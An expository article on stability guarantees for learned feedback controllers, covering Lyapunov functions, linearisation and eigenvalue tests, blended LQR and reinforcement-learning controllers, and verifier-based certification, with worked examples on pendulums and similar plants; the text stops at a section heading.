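# Stability and performance guarantees for learned controllers, and learning as a dynamical system

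## Feedback loops, learned controllers, and the meaning of stability and performance

Control theory studies how to make a physical or simulated system behave as intended by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat does this for a room and an autopilot for an aircraft. For most of the field's history, engineers worked out the rule for acting by hand from the system's equations. A learned controller is a rule, often a neural network, that a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error. Such controllers now race drones and move the legs of walking robots, two of the applications in the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026).

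Good trial results do not show how a controller will behave in untested states. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that testing alone cannot supply the guarantees that safety-critical uses require. Such a guarantee is a proof, so it requires an exact definition of the property being proved.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

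Engineers call the system under control the plant. At time step k it has a state x(k), a list of numbers that, together with the inputs to come, fixes its future. The controller applies an input u(k), and the plant moves to

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)).

The controller, also called the policy, is a rule u = π(x). Substituting this rule into the plant gives the closed loop, x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))), which has no free input. Stability is a property of the closed loop, so the same π can stabilize one plant and destabilize another.

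The standard picture is an inverted pendulum: a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at the pivot below. The state consists of the angle φ from upright and the angular velocity ω, and the input u is the motor's torque. For small time steps of length h,

φ(k+1) = φ(k) + h·ω(k)

ω(k+1) = ω(k) + h·[(g/l)·sin φ(k) − (b/ml²)·ω(k) + u(k)/(ml²)],

where g is gravity, l the rod's length, m the mass and b the friction. With the motor off, the gravity term pushes the rod further from upright the more it leans, so the controller has to push back harder than gravity does.

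An equilibrium is a state at which the closed loop stays if undisturbed. A pendulum balanced upright and motionless is at an equilibrium even with the motor off, but the slightest touch makes it fall. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the usual definitions, with the equilibrium placed at x = 0. The equilibrium is stable if for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that every trajectory starting within δ of it stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Stability matters as much as convergence, because a pendulum can converge to the upright position even if it first falls and swings all the way round.

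Exponential stability also bounds how fast the state converges: ‖x(k)‖ ≤ C·‖x(0)‖·e^(−λk) for some positive constants C and λ. An engineer who knows C and λ can calculate the longest the loop could take to shrink a disturbance to a tenth of its size. Asymptotic stability alone guarantees convergence but sets no minimum rate.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. It specifies which states are "close enough", which the definitions above leave open. In *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, Tedrake (2024) uses the continuous-time system dx/dt = −x + x³. Its state decays to zero from 0.9 but diverges to infinity from 1.1. The region of attraction is the open interval from −1 to 1, and experiments run only near zero would not reveal where it ends.

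### Stability and cost can come apart

Performance is the value of a stated cost along a trajectory, typically a sum over time of γ^k·ℓ(x(k), u(k)). The stage cost ℓ penalises distance from the target and motor effort. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. Reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward, which is the negative of a cost.

For the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), let the cost be the undiscounted sum of x². The controller u = −x³ gives x(k+1) = x(k)·(1 − x(k)²), which converges to zero from every start between −√2 and √2. From a start at 0.5, however, its total cost is infinite, because the state is the starting value multiplied by all the factors (1 − x²) so far, and that product can shrink to zero only if the sum of the x² terms diverges. The controller u = x³ − x gives x(k+1) = x(k)³. Its total cost from 0.5 is about 0.27, but from 1.1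 the state diverges. Suppose a tester starts 999 runs at 0.5 and one at 1.1, and assigns a cost of 100 to any run that diverges. The average cost is then only about 0.37, even though the loop is unstable from one of the two starting states tested.

An optimal controller can be unstable. Let the plant be x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) and let the cost be the sum of u², so that only control effort is penalised. The optimal controller does nothing, which gives zero cost but lets the state double at every step. Among controllers that stabilise the plant, the one with the lowest cost is u = −1.5x, with a total cost of 3x(0)². *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2017) treats the general case of non-negative stage costs and distinguishes the best cost over all controllers from the best cost over the stable ones. Both solve Bellman's equation, the recursion behind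 dynamic programming and much of reinforcement learning, so an algorithm can solve the equation and still return the unstable controller.

The obvious fix for that example is to penalize the state as well, but discounting can undo it. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies linear plants with a quadratic cost on both state and input. One of its plants has two states and is stable without control (eigenvalues 0.97 and −0.97), yet the optimal controller makes it unstable for discount factors γ between 0.02 and 0.12. Optimality only forces the state at step k, multiplied by γ^(k/2), to shrink, so the state itself may grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step, which is nearly threefold at γ = 0.12. Discount factors in practice are usually much closer to 1. Stability is guaranteed for these linear plants once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the plant, which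 a learner may not know.

### Lyapunov's theorem

Nobody can check convergence by running the loop from every starting state. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round the trajectories altogether. In discrete time, suppose a continuous function V satisfies, on some neighbourhood D of the equilibrium,

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x in D, and V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every other x in D,

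where f now stands for the whole closed loop. Then the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. In continuous time, with dx/dt = f(x), the last condition becomes dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0. If V lies between two constant multiples of ‖x‖² and dV/dt ≤ −αV for some α > 0, the convergence is exponential.

Bof and colleagues prove stability first, then convergence. Picture V as the height of a bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium. For stability, a state that starts below some height stays in the part of the bowl below that height, and making that part small keeps the state close to the equilibrium. For convergence, V falls at every step and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some height c. If c were positive, the state would stay forever in a ring that excludes the bottom, where V drops by at least some fixed positive amount at each step. Enough of these drops would carry V below c, which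 is a contradiction. Hence c is zero, and the state goes to the equilibrium.

V was originally modeled on energy. Tedrake works through the example of a pendulum hanging down with friction and no motor. Its mechanical energy changes at the rate −b·ω², which is never positive but is zero whenever the pendulum stops at the top of a swing, so the strict inequality fails. By LaSalle's invariance principle, the state must still converge to a set in which it can remain while V stays constant, and a pendulum at the top of its swing cannot remain there. Mechanical energy cannot serve as V for the inverted pendulum because potential energy is greatest at upright, so the controller has to make some other function, with its minimum at upright, decrease over time.

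A valid V also yields an estimate of the region of attraction. Any bounded set of the form V(x) ≤ ρ lies inside the region if V decreases everywhere on the set except at the equilibrium. The region may not include all of D, even if V decreases throughout D, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still decreasing. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x²/2, the rate of change of V is −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, so every trajectory that starts with V < 1/2 converges to the equilibrium at 0. This estimate is exact, but estimates are usually smaller than the true region. Finding and checking V for a neural network takes heavy computation.

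Cost and stability meet again here. The undiscounted optimal cost-to-go, meaning the total cost still to be paid from state x, falls by exactly the stage cost at each step, so with positive stage costs it is itself a Lyapunov function. Discounting spoils this. From V(x) = ℓ + γ·V(next state) it follows that

V(next state) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)·V(x) − ℓ]/γ,

which is negative only where ℓ exceeds (1 − γ)·V(x). In the two-state example of de Brusse and colleagues this test succeeds only for γ of 0.97 or more, although the loop is in fact stable for every γ above 0.12. A weaker condition of their own certifies stability down to 0.30. Failure to find a certificate is therefore poor evidence that a loop is unstable.

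### Two systems, one fast and one slow

So far the controller has been fixed. A learned controller has parameters θ, such as the weights of a network, and a learning rule that changes them. Two dynamical systems are then in play:

- the plant under a fixed controller, x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k); θ)), whose state is x;
- the learning rule, for instance θ(j+1) = θ(j) − α·G(θ(j)), whose state is θ, where G estimates the gradient of the cost and α is the step size.

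When training ends before deployment, θ is constant and a stability proof concerns only the plant and its frozen controller. The controller still influences which states it encounters. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes how switching on a network trained on data recorded under another controller shifts the distribution of states away from the training distribution.

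When learning continues during operation, both systems run at once. Adaptive control has dealt with this arrangement for decades. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) describes a hierarchy in which ordinary feedback corrects disturbances to the plant's state, while an adaptation loop above it measures performance and corrects the controller's parameters. If a change in the plant makes its oscillations die out too slowly, the upper loop retunes the controller until the intended damping returns. The combined system is nonlinear even if the plant and controller are both linear, because the parameters that multiply the measurements depend on earlier measurements.

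Lippi sets out conditions under which the two systems can be analysed separately. For every fixed θ, a conventional controller running underneath must bring the plant exponentially fast to a resting state that depends on θ. The loss of the settled plant is then a function of θ alone, and gradient descent lowers it at each step provided the step size stays below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature of that loss. This bound does not depend on how quickly the plant settles, because the proof assumes that it has already settled. Learning must also be slow relative to the plant, which is a separate condition. In the accompanying simulation of a nonlinear oscillator, L could not be determined, and Lippi instead capped the size of the gradient as a rule of thumb. Without the cap, the network overreacted to passing disturbances and the mechanism chattered.

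### How controllers are learned, and what each method can promise

In reinforcement learning, a program tries inputs, observes the rewards and adjusts the controller to increase them. Model-free reinforcement learning does this without building a model of the plant. Imitation learning fits a controller to the recorded decisions of an expert, who may be a person or a slow planning algorithm. The third main approach is to learn a model of f from data and then design a controller for that model, preferably allowing for the model's error. Schoellig and colleagues compare these approaches and several related ones in a table, condensed here. The guarantees in the table are representative examples, and each depends on the assumptions listed beside it.

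| Method | What it needs besides data | Guarantee for the closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model by regression | A plant that is linear, at least locally, or whose nonlinear terms are known in form | Stability despite bounded model error; constraints hold, always or with a set probability |
| Neural-network model | An architecture; sometimes physical structure | Stability through bounds on how steeply the network's output can change |
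| Bayesian linear regression | Known nonlinear terms, a prior and a noise model | Constraints hold with a set probability or within worst-case bounds; overconfident if the terms are wrong |
| Gaussian process (a model with an error bar on each prediction) | A prior mean, a covariance function and a noise model | Constraints hold with a set probability; stability under further conditions |
| Feedback gain computed directly from data | A linear plant, or known nonlinear terms; sufficiently varied data | Stability, also under bounded noise; a computable region of attraction |
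| Data-driven predictive control | A long enough planning horizon, tuning, sufficiently varied data | Stability, robustness and constraint satisfaction |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | A reward function and a definition of states and actions | None intrinsic |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same; optionally some structure in the model | Safety through added Lyapunov or barrier functions, filters or soft constraints |
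| Imitation learning | An expert | Constraints hold despite imitation error, through safety margins or projection |
| Bayesian optimisation of a controller's settings | A fixed controller structure and a prior over its performance | Whatever the structure already ensures; safe tuning |

Stronger guarantees come with stronger assumptions. Even when a gain is computed directly from data rather than from a model, the guarantee assumes that the plant is linear or that the form of its nonlinear terms is known. Model-free reinforcement learning assumes the least and provides no stability guarantee, because its updates use sampled rewards and never produce an error bound that a stability proof could use.

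"None intrinsic" means that any proof has to come from outside the learning method, either by verifying the finished controller or by adding a safety filter, a program that alters inputs about to lead to a violation. The controller may still be stable without such a proof. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate a safety filter on a pole balanced on a moving cart. With the filter in place throughout training, the learner kept the cart inside its permitted range and reached high rewards after fewer interactions than the unfiltered learner. The filter enforces limits on the cart's position, and convergence of the pole to upright would need a separate condition.

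### Local, regional, global and probabilistic guarantees

"Stable" in a paper's abstract can refer to claims of very different strength. A local guarantee means that the system converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough, without specifying how close. A stable linear approximation of the loop provides this kind of guarantee, but a pendulum that recovers from a lean of one degree could still fall from a lean of two.

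A regional guarantee specifies the set of states it covers, for example every state with V(x) ≤ ρ. This is often the most useful kind of guarantee for a learned controller, because one can compare the set with the disturbances expected in service. Uncertainty about the plant shrinks the set. In the earlier example, V = x²/2 certifies the region |x| < 1. Tedrake then replaces the cubic term x³ with a·x³, where a is known only to lie between 3/4 and 3/2. The region that V certifies for every such a is |x| < √(2/3), or about 0.82.

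A global guarantee covers all states. The proof requires V to decrease everywhere except at the equilibrium, and to grow without bound as x does, so that no trajectory can drift to infinity while V still falls. A globally asymptotically stable equilibrium must be the only equilibrium, which rules out a global guarantee for many loops. If the pendulum's controller applies no torque when the rod hangs straight down at rest, the rod stays there, so it is impossible to prove that the rod converges to upright from every state.

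Probabilistic guarantees differ along another axis, and any of the other three can take a probabilistic form. The chance may lie in the data. A statement that holds with probability 95% over the training sample leaves a 5% risk that the sample was misleading, in which case the controller may fail every time it runs. Or the chance may lie in noise acting on the plant during operation. For that case Schoellig and colleagues give a version of Lyapunov's theorem in which V has to fall only on average:

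E[V(x(k+1)) given x(k)] − V(x(k)) ≤ −ℓ(x(k)) + c,

with a positive stage cost ℓ and a constant c ≥ 0 for the effect of the noise. Adding this up over N steps and dividing by N shows that the average expected cost is at most V(x(0))/N + c, hence at most c in the long run. One inequality thus bounds both the state and the cost. If c is zero, the expected distance from the equilibrium goes to zero. If c is positive, the state hovers around the equilibrium, and a single run can still stray far from it.

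## What a stable linearised model proves about the real loop

A local guarantee is the easiest kind to obtain, but it does not specify how close to the equilibrium the loop must start. It requires computing one matrix and its eigenvalues, which a laptop can do in a moment even when the controller is a large network.

### From a network to a matrix

Suppose the equilibrium is at x = 0 with zero input, so that f(0, 0) = 0 and π(0) = 0. Very near it a smooth plant is almost linear, f(x, u) ≈ Ax + Bu, where A holds the rates at which the next state changes with the present state and B the rates at which it changes with the input. A smooth controller is almost linear too, π(x) ≈ Kx, where K is the slope of the network at the equilibrium. Putting the second into the first gives

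x(k+1) = (A + BK)·x(k) + r(x(k)),

with a remainder r that shrinks faster than x does. The linearised model is what remains after dropping r.

For a network with one hidden layer, u = W₂·tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the chain rule gives K = W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 − tanh²(b₁). However many weights the network has, K has only one row per input and one column per state. For the inverted pendulum it is a pair of numbers (k₁, k₂), and A + BK has the rows

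(1, h) and (h·(g/l + k₁/ml²), 1 + h·(k₂ − b)/ml²).

With g/l = 10, ml² = 1, no friction and h = 0.05, the eigenvalues are 1.16 and 0.84 when the motor is off. A network with slope (−20, −5) changes them to a complex pair of absolute value 0.88. This calculation uses only the network's slope at the upright position, so it doesn't depend on what the network does at a lean of ten degrees.

A trained network seldom outputs exactly zero at the target, so the target is usually not an equilibrium. To correct this, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) subtract the network's output at the target from its output everywhere in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers on Matrix Lie*. They then estimate the closed-loop matrix numerically by perturbing each state coordinate up and down and recording the next state.

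### The indirect method

Lyapunov's indirect method judges the nonlinear loop by the eigenvalues of A + BK. For a smooth loop in discrete time:

- If every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable.
- If at least one eigenvalue has absolute value above 1, the equilibrium is unstable.
- If the largest absolute value is exactly 1, the linear model decides nothing.

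The proof of the first statement shows where its limits come from. Write M for A + BK. When all eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle, the equation MᵀPM − P = −I has a positive definite solution P, and V(x) = xᵀPx falls by exactly ‖x‖² at each step of the linear model. In the real loop the remainder interferes. If ‖r(x)‖ ≤ c‖x‖² near the equilibrium, then

V(next state) − V(x) ≤ −‖x‖² + 2c‖PM‖·‖x‖³ + c²‖P‖·‖x‖⁴.

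For small enough x, the first term dominates and V decreases. How small x must be depends on c, which measures how sharply the plant and the network curve. A, B and K do not determine c.

If the linearised model has an eigenvalue outside the unit circle, some trajectories of the real loop leave a fixed neighbourhood of the equilibrium, however close to it they start, but they need not go far.

The loops x(k+1) = x − x³, x(k+1) = x + x³ and x(k+1) = x all have eigenvalue 1, which is on the unit circle. From small starts, the first converges, the second drifts away and the third stays where it is. The first loop, which earlier had an infinite total cost, converges more slowly than any exponential. It must, because a smooth loop is locally exponentially stable if and only if all its eigenvalues lie strictly inside the unit circle, as Tariq and colleagues prove.

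Tariq and colleagues ran the test on 48 policies that turn or move a rigid body to a goal. They had trained these with four reinforcement learning algorithms on four tasks, three runs each. A policy passed if its largest estimated eigenvalue was at most 0.99 in absolute value, and 39 did. The nine failures included all six policies that two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, produced for the hardest task, controlling position and orientation in three dimensions. Those six bring the body near the goal, where it settles without reaching it. They fail the local test because the goal, which the offset correction makes an equilibrium, is unstable.

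For controllers of orientation alone, passing the test rules out a global guarantee. If the goal is locally exponentially stable, Lefschetz's theorem from topology implies that the loop has a second equilibrium among the rotations. In the plane, for example, a continuous controller that turns the body towards the goal from both sides has to switch from clockwise to anticlockwise at some angle other than the goal, where it does not turn the body at all.

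### Networks with kinks

The indirect method needs a slope at the equilibrium, and a ReLU network does not have a slope everywhere. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0, so the network is linear on each of many flat-sided regions of state space. The equilibrium usually falls inside one of these regions, where the slope exists and the theorem applies as before. A kink further out, such as the one where a motor reaches its maximum torque, does not affect the local claim.

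The difficult case is a hidden unit that switches exactly at the equilibrium. In a ReLU network without bias terms, every hidden unit does this. Several regions then meet at x = 0, each with its own slope, and checking the eigenvalues of each region separately proves nothing. Consider the plant y(k+1) = −0.9·y(k−1) + u(k), whose state is the two latest values of y, under the two-unit ReLU controller

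u = −1.8·max(0, y) + 0.5·max(0, −y).

The closed-loop matrix has eigenvalues of absolute value 0.95 both when y is positive and when y is negative, so each linear piece is stable on its own. Yet starting from y(−1) = 0 and y(0) = 1, the loop produces 1, −1.8, 0, 1.62, −2.92, 0, 2.62, growing by 62% every three steps. A loop can also be stable when one of its linear pieces is unstable. The loop that sends x to −2x when x is positive and to −x/4 when x is negative halves the state every two steps, although the slope of −2 would be unstable on its own.

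A stability proof at such a point must cover all the adjoining regions together, for example with a single V that decreases in each of them. Tariq and colleagues avoid the problem by using smooth activation functions.

### Three policies that the linear model misjudges

Let the plant be x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), with a motor that can deliver at most |u| = 1. Without control, the state grows by half at every step. Once |x| exceeds 2, no control can bring the state back, because even full effort only reduces its next magnitude to 1.5|x| − 1, which is greater than |x|.

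Policy A is u = −sat(1.5x), where sat clips its argument to the range from −1 to 1. When |x| is at most 2/3, the policy cancels the plant's motion and the next state is 0. When |x| is between 2/3 and 2, the motor is at its limit. For positive x, the next state is then 1.5x − 1, which is smaller than x. The distance to 2 grows by half at each step, so the state soon drops below 2/3 and then lands on 0. The region of attraction is |x| < 2, the largest that any controller could achieve here.

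Policy B also applies u = −1.5x, but only up to |x| = 0.1. Its output then fades linearly to zero at |x| = 0.2 and stays zero beyond. For positive x in the fading zone, the next state is 3x − 0.3, which equals x at 0.15. A state that starts just below 0.15 moves down to 0, while one that starts just above it grows past 0.2, where the control is zero, and continues to grow without bound. A ReLU network with four hidden units can reproduce this policy exactly.

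Policy C is gentler, with u = −sat(0.6x). The next state is 0.9x when |x| is at most 5/3, and when |x| is between 5/3 and 2 the saturated motor still moves the state towards zero.

| Policy | Slope at 0 | Eigenvalue | Region of attraction | From x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 0 | \|x\| < 2 | 0.5, then 0 |
| B | −1.5 | 0 | \|x\| < 0.15 | 1.5, 2.25, diverges |
| C | −0.6 | 0.9 | \|x\| < 2 | below 0.1 after 22 steps |

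A and B have the same linearised model, although one region is thirteen times as wide as the other. B also looks better than C in the linearised model, since an eigenvalue of 0 means faster convergence than 0.9. B does converge faster from states within 0.1 of the target, but an engineer who expected disturbances of 0.5 would be right to choose C.

Reward-based training does not exclude a policy like B if the training runs start close to the target. For trained controllers, the region supported by the linear model can also be much smaller than the true region. Tariq and colleagues examined seven loops for planar motion in which the actuators pushed along axes 30 or 40 degrees off. All seven passed the eigenvalue test. The regions that the linear model's quadratic function V could support ranged from 0.6% to 76.5% of the starting errors. Every sampled start in the tested ball, which covered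 about 82% of the starting errors, converged. Proving a region for the real loop requires a certificate checked over a whole set of states.

### Transient growth

Eigenvalues describe what a linear model does in the long run. In the short run it may do something else. Let M have the rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every trajectory goes to zero. From the start (0, 1) the state after k steps is

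(10k·0.9^(k−1), 0.9^k).

The first coordinate is 10 after one step and peaks at 38.7 after nine. The state does not fall back below its original size until step 63. In the bound C·‖x(0)‖·e^(−λk) that defines exponential stability, the eigenvalues limit the rate λ, and the constant C must be large enough for the bound to hold at the peak, so here C is at least 38.

A linear loop recovers from any hump, but a nonlinear loop may not. Add a small cubic term:

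x₁(k+1) = 0.9x₁ + 10x₂ + 0.01x₁³

x₂(k+1) = 0.9x₂.

The linearised model at the origin is still M. If x₂ is zero, every start with |x₁| below √10, about 3.16, converges. The start (0, 0.1) is much closer to the origin than that limit, but x₁ passes 3.16 on the fifth step and 10 on the ninth, and the loop diverges. Removing the coupling term 10x₂ leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but (0, 0.1) then converges without any growth.

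An engineer can see this danger in the matrix M, but not in its eigenvalues. Solving MᵀPM − P = −I gives a V that weights x₂² about 5,000 times as heavily as x₁², so a level set of V crosses the x₁ axis about 71 times as far out as the x₂ axis. The hump can be seen by inspecting P or computing the powers of M.

The stability of the same matrix is also sensitive to small errors in its entries. If the entry that is now zero were ε, the eigenvalues would be 0.9 ± √(10ε), and ε = 0.001 is enough to put one of them at 1. Without the coupling, the matrix would remain stable under errors of almost 0.1. When A and B are themselves estimated from data, an eigenvalue of 0.9 therefore does not show how large the estimation error can be before the conclusion of stability fails.

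### Does reinforcement learning need help near the target?

Training on a reward tends to bring the state close to the target and keep it there. In *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, de Priester and Sanfelice (2026) prove a version of this for deterministic plants. A controller that is nearly optimal for the ordinary discounted objective steers the state into a neighbourhood of the target, a property called practical stability. The neighbourhood shrinks to nothing as the network's error goes to zero and the discount factor then goes to 1. They conclude that changing the objective is often unnecessary, and that exact convergence is practically impossible to guarantee with a network.

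The six policies that settled beside their goal fit this description. Whether the leftover error is acceptable depends on the task. Zhang and Capel (*LEOC*, 2020) measured this error on a simulated pendulum after a brief push at the upright position. A controller trained with DDPG, a model-free algorithm, came to rest 1.8 degrees off on average. One trained with PILCO, which learns a model of the plant, averaged 0.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees.

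Exact convergence cannot be achieved with a network alone, but a designer can write the controller so that the network's contribution is zero at the one point where its error would prevent it.

Zoboli, Andrieu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Policies with local LQR guarantees for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems*, do this with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the controller with the lowest quadratic cost for a known linear plant. Let K* be its gain for the linearised plant, P the matrix of its cost-to-go xᵀPx, and μ the network. The controller is

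π(x) = K*x + h(x)·(μ(x) − K*x), with h(x) = tanh(α·xᵀPx/c).

At the origin, h and its gradient are zero, so the second term adds nothing to the controller's slope, which is K* for every setting of the weights, including the random ones at the start of training. Far from the origin, h is close to 1 and the network largely determines the control output. The positive constants α and c set the width of the transition.

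Their reward takes care of discounting, which can make an optimal linear controller unstable. The undiscounted LQR satisfies

xᵀPx = min over u of [xᵀQx + uᵀRu + V(next state)],

where V(x) = xᵀPx and Q and R are the cost weights on state and input. Multiply both sides by γ and add (1 − γ)·xᵀPx. The result is Bellman's equation for a discounted problem with weights γQ + (1 − γ)P on the state and γR on the input, and it has the same V and the same minimising input. A learner that receives these modified weights as its reward therefore has K* as its optimal gain on the linearised plant for any γ above zero.

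*Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses the reward to obtain stability, in continuous time. It bases the running cost ℓ on a control Lyapunov function, which some available input can always decrease. If ℓ is at least (γ + λ) times the optimal cost, where γ is now a discount rate and λ is positive, then ℓ outweighs the discounting and the optimal cost decays exponentially. The theorem covers the optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

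### What the blended controllers do in tests

Zhang and Capel's LEOC blends controllers in a similar way, with π(x) = r(x)·G(x) + (1 − r(x))·H(x), where G is the LQR controller, H is the learned one, and r = 1/(1 + d)² for a weighted squared distance d from the target. At the target, r equals 1 and its gradient is zero, so π has the same value and slope as G there. They tried it on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a car that has to climb a hill and stay at the top.

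On the pendulum, the blended controllers cut the standing error to less than a trillionth of a degree. They settled in 26 time steps, the same as the linear controller, while DDPG averaged 29 and PILCO 49. Their overshoot was under half a degree, compared with more than five degrees for PILCO. Zhang and Capel also varied masses and gravity from half to five times their training values, and the blended controllers again did as well as the linear one.

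Both sets of tests began at or near the target, where a blended controller is almost identical to the linear controller, so they confirm the theorem on slopes but provide little evidence about the learned part. The training curves are better evidence on that part because they include the approach to the target. Blending did not lengthen training. On the cart-pole it did not shorten training either, possibly because the linear part stays inactive while the cart is away from the centre, even when the pole is balanced.

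Zhang and Capel also prove that the blend loses none of the network's flexibility, in that it can approximate any target function with an arbitrarily small average error. They prove this by shrinking the zone where the linear controller dominates until the zone vanishes. (They write that the widths λᵢ go to infinity, but by their own formula the widths have to go to zero.) Policy B shows what such a controller can look like when the zone is narrow and the network performs poorly outside it.

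### Learning the gain along with the policy

Both blends need A and B in advance. Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, drop that requirement. Their method extends soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a randomised policy and rewards it for staying varied. It works as follows:

1. Whenever the state comes within a set distance of the origin, record what happens, first with zero input and later with non-zero inputs.
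2. Fit A to the zero-input records by least squares, and then B to the others.
3. Compute the LQR gain for the fitted A and B.
4. Add two penalties to the policy's training loss, one for the difference between the slope of the policy's mean and that gain, and one for any output at the origin.
5. After training, subtract the remaining output at the origin and use the mean of the policy, without the randomness.

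Estimating the gain during training worked better than estimating it beforehand. With the gain known from the start, the learner spent most of its time near the origin and did poorly elsewhere.

Quartz and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a cart-pole, and two- and three-dimensional quadrotors, and compared its accumulated quadratic cost with that of soft actor-critic and PPO, another standard algorithm. With its randomness turned off, soft actor-critic reached a small neighbourhood of the origin in all four systems and stayed there. Only the method with the slope penalty converged to the origin itself, as fifty plotted trajectories per system show.

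The penalty makes the slope approximately right, whereas the blending formulas make it exactly right. The accompanying theorem therefore has to assume that the learned gain can come as close as desired to the optimal gain, and also that soft actor-critic can find a nearly optimal policy. In the proof, the nearly optimal policy first brings the state into a small ball, where the argument then relies on the linearised model. The proof requires the eigenvalues to have negative real parts, which is the stability test for continuous time. In discrete time, an eigenvalue of −1.5 has a negative real part but is unstable. This mistake is easy to repair, since a small enough error in the gain also keeps the eigenvalues inside the unit circle.

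The handover between the stages is a more serious difficulty. The linear model is reliable only within a ball whose size depends on the policy, so a policy close to the optimum with the correct slope may still have a ball too small for the first stage to reach. Suppose policy A is changed only for x between 0.01 and 0.05, so that every state from 0.025 to 0.035 moves to 0.03. The input changes by no more than 0.03 anywhere and the slope at the origin is still −1.5, but the loop now has a second resting point at 0.03 that attracts nearby states. A complete proof would need a bound on how sharply the network may bend near the origin. Quartz and colleagues dealt with this problem for the pendulum by formally verifying a region of attraction, but their tool could not handle the larger systems.

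### Does fixing the linear part exclude good controllers?

Insisting on a linear core need not rule out better designs. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback plus learnable* (Furieri, 2026) considers continuous-time plants dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u and smooth controllers that may have memory. It shows that every such controller that makes the equilibrium locally exponentially stable is the sum of a linear feedback that stabilises the linearised plant and the output of an internal system that is locally exponentially stable. Conversely, every such sum is locally stabilising, provided that the parts fit together in the right way.

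The correct proof treats the loop as a chain. The controller runs a copy of the plant model and compares its prediction with the measured state, and the prediction error dies out on its own. The learned internal system receives only this error, so it comes to rest too. The plant is then left with a stabilising linear feedback and disturbances that fade. Furieri's proof adds up a Lyapunov function for each link, with weights on the prediction error and the learned system large enough to outweigh their effect on the plant. The construction requires the true f and g, because the prediction error is sure to die out on its own only if the copy is exact.

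Simply adding a network to a linear feedback, u = Kx + network(x), gives no such guarantee, because the network's slope adds to K. Furieri compared this plain addition with the structured controller on a cart with a pendulum that had to reach a target while its tip avoided two obstacles. All the controllers had about 7,300 parameters. Of five training runs with an added feedforward network, one failed because of instability and two others had sharp jumps in cost. The structured controller reached a lower training loss in fewer episodes. An added recurrent network ended with a similar loss, but without the guarantee.

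The starting positions in that test clustered around a point two units from the target. The theorem shows that some region of attraction exists but not that it reaches that far, so the simulation is the only evidence of convergence from those positions.

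## Proving stability with a Lyapunov function and a neural network verifier

Linearisation does not show how far from the target a controller still works. Engineers can find this out with a Lyapunov function V, because every state in a suitable level set of V converges to the target. Such a V is hard to write down by hand for a neural network controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as V and use a verifier to prove that it decreases. Accuracy of 99.9% on test images would be excellent for an image classifier, but a V that decreases at 99.9% of states does not prove convergence, since the loop may get stuck among the other 0.1%.

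### Training the controller and V together

The usual procedure, counterexample-guided training, runs as follows:

1. Represent the controller and V as networks.
2. Train both on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to be positive or fails to decrease.
3. Freeze the weights and search for counterexamples, meaning states that violate these conditions.
4. Add the counterexamples to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the search finds none.
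5. Run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a violation, return to step 4.

A good design satisfies some of the conditions before training starts. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, build in the offset correction that makes the target an equilibrium. Their controller is φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, clipped to the motor's limits, where φ is a network, x* the target and u* the input that holds the plant there. Their V is

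V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

with a second network φ_V, a trainable matrix R and a small ε > 0. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else by construction, so only the decrease condition is left to train and prove.

The search in step 3 is usually projected gradient descent. The program starts from many random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and clips it back into the region. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, take 60 such steps of length 0.04 in a box scaled to run from −1 to 1. In one experiment they add a particle swarm, which needs no gradients, because saturated tanh units make gradients vanish. Earlier methods called a slow solver inside the training loop. Yang and colleagues showed that the faster gradient search is enough to guide training, and that the verifier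 doesn't need to run until the end.

Training on counterexamples is a good way to repair a controller that nearly works. From a poor starting point, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them, so many methods start from an LQR solution. Even when the search finds no counterexamples, the network may be needlessly hard to verify. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a remedy called certified training. Because the verifier's bounds are differentiable in the weights, training can raise the proved lower bound directly. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced a controller that took a fifth of the time to verify.

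### Why the level set has to be invariant

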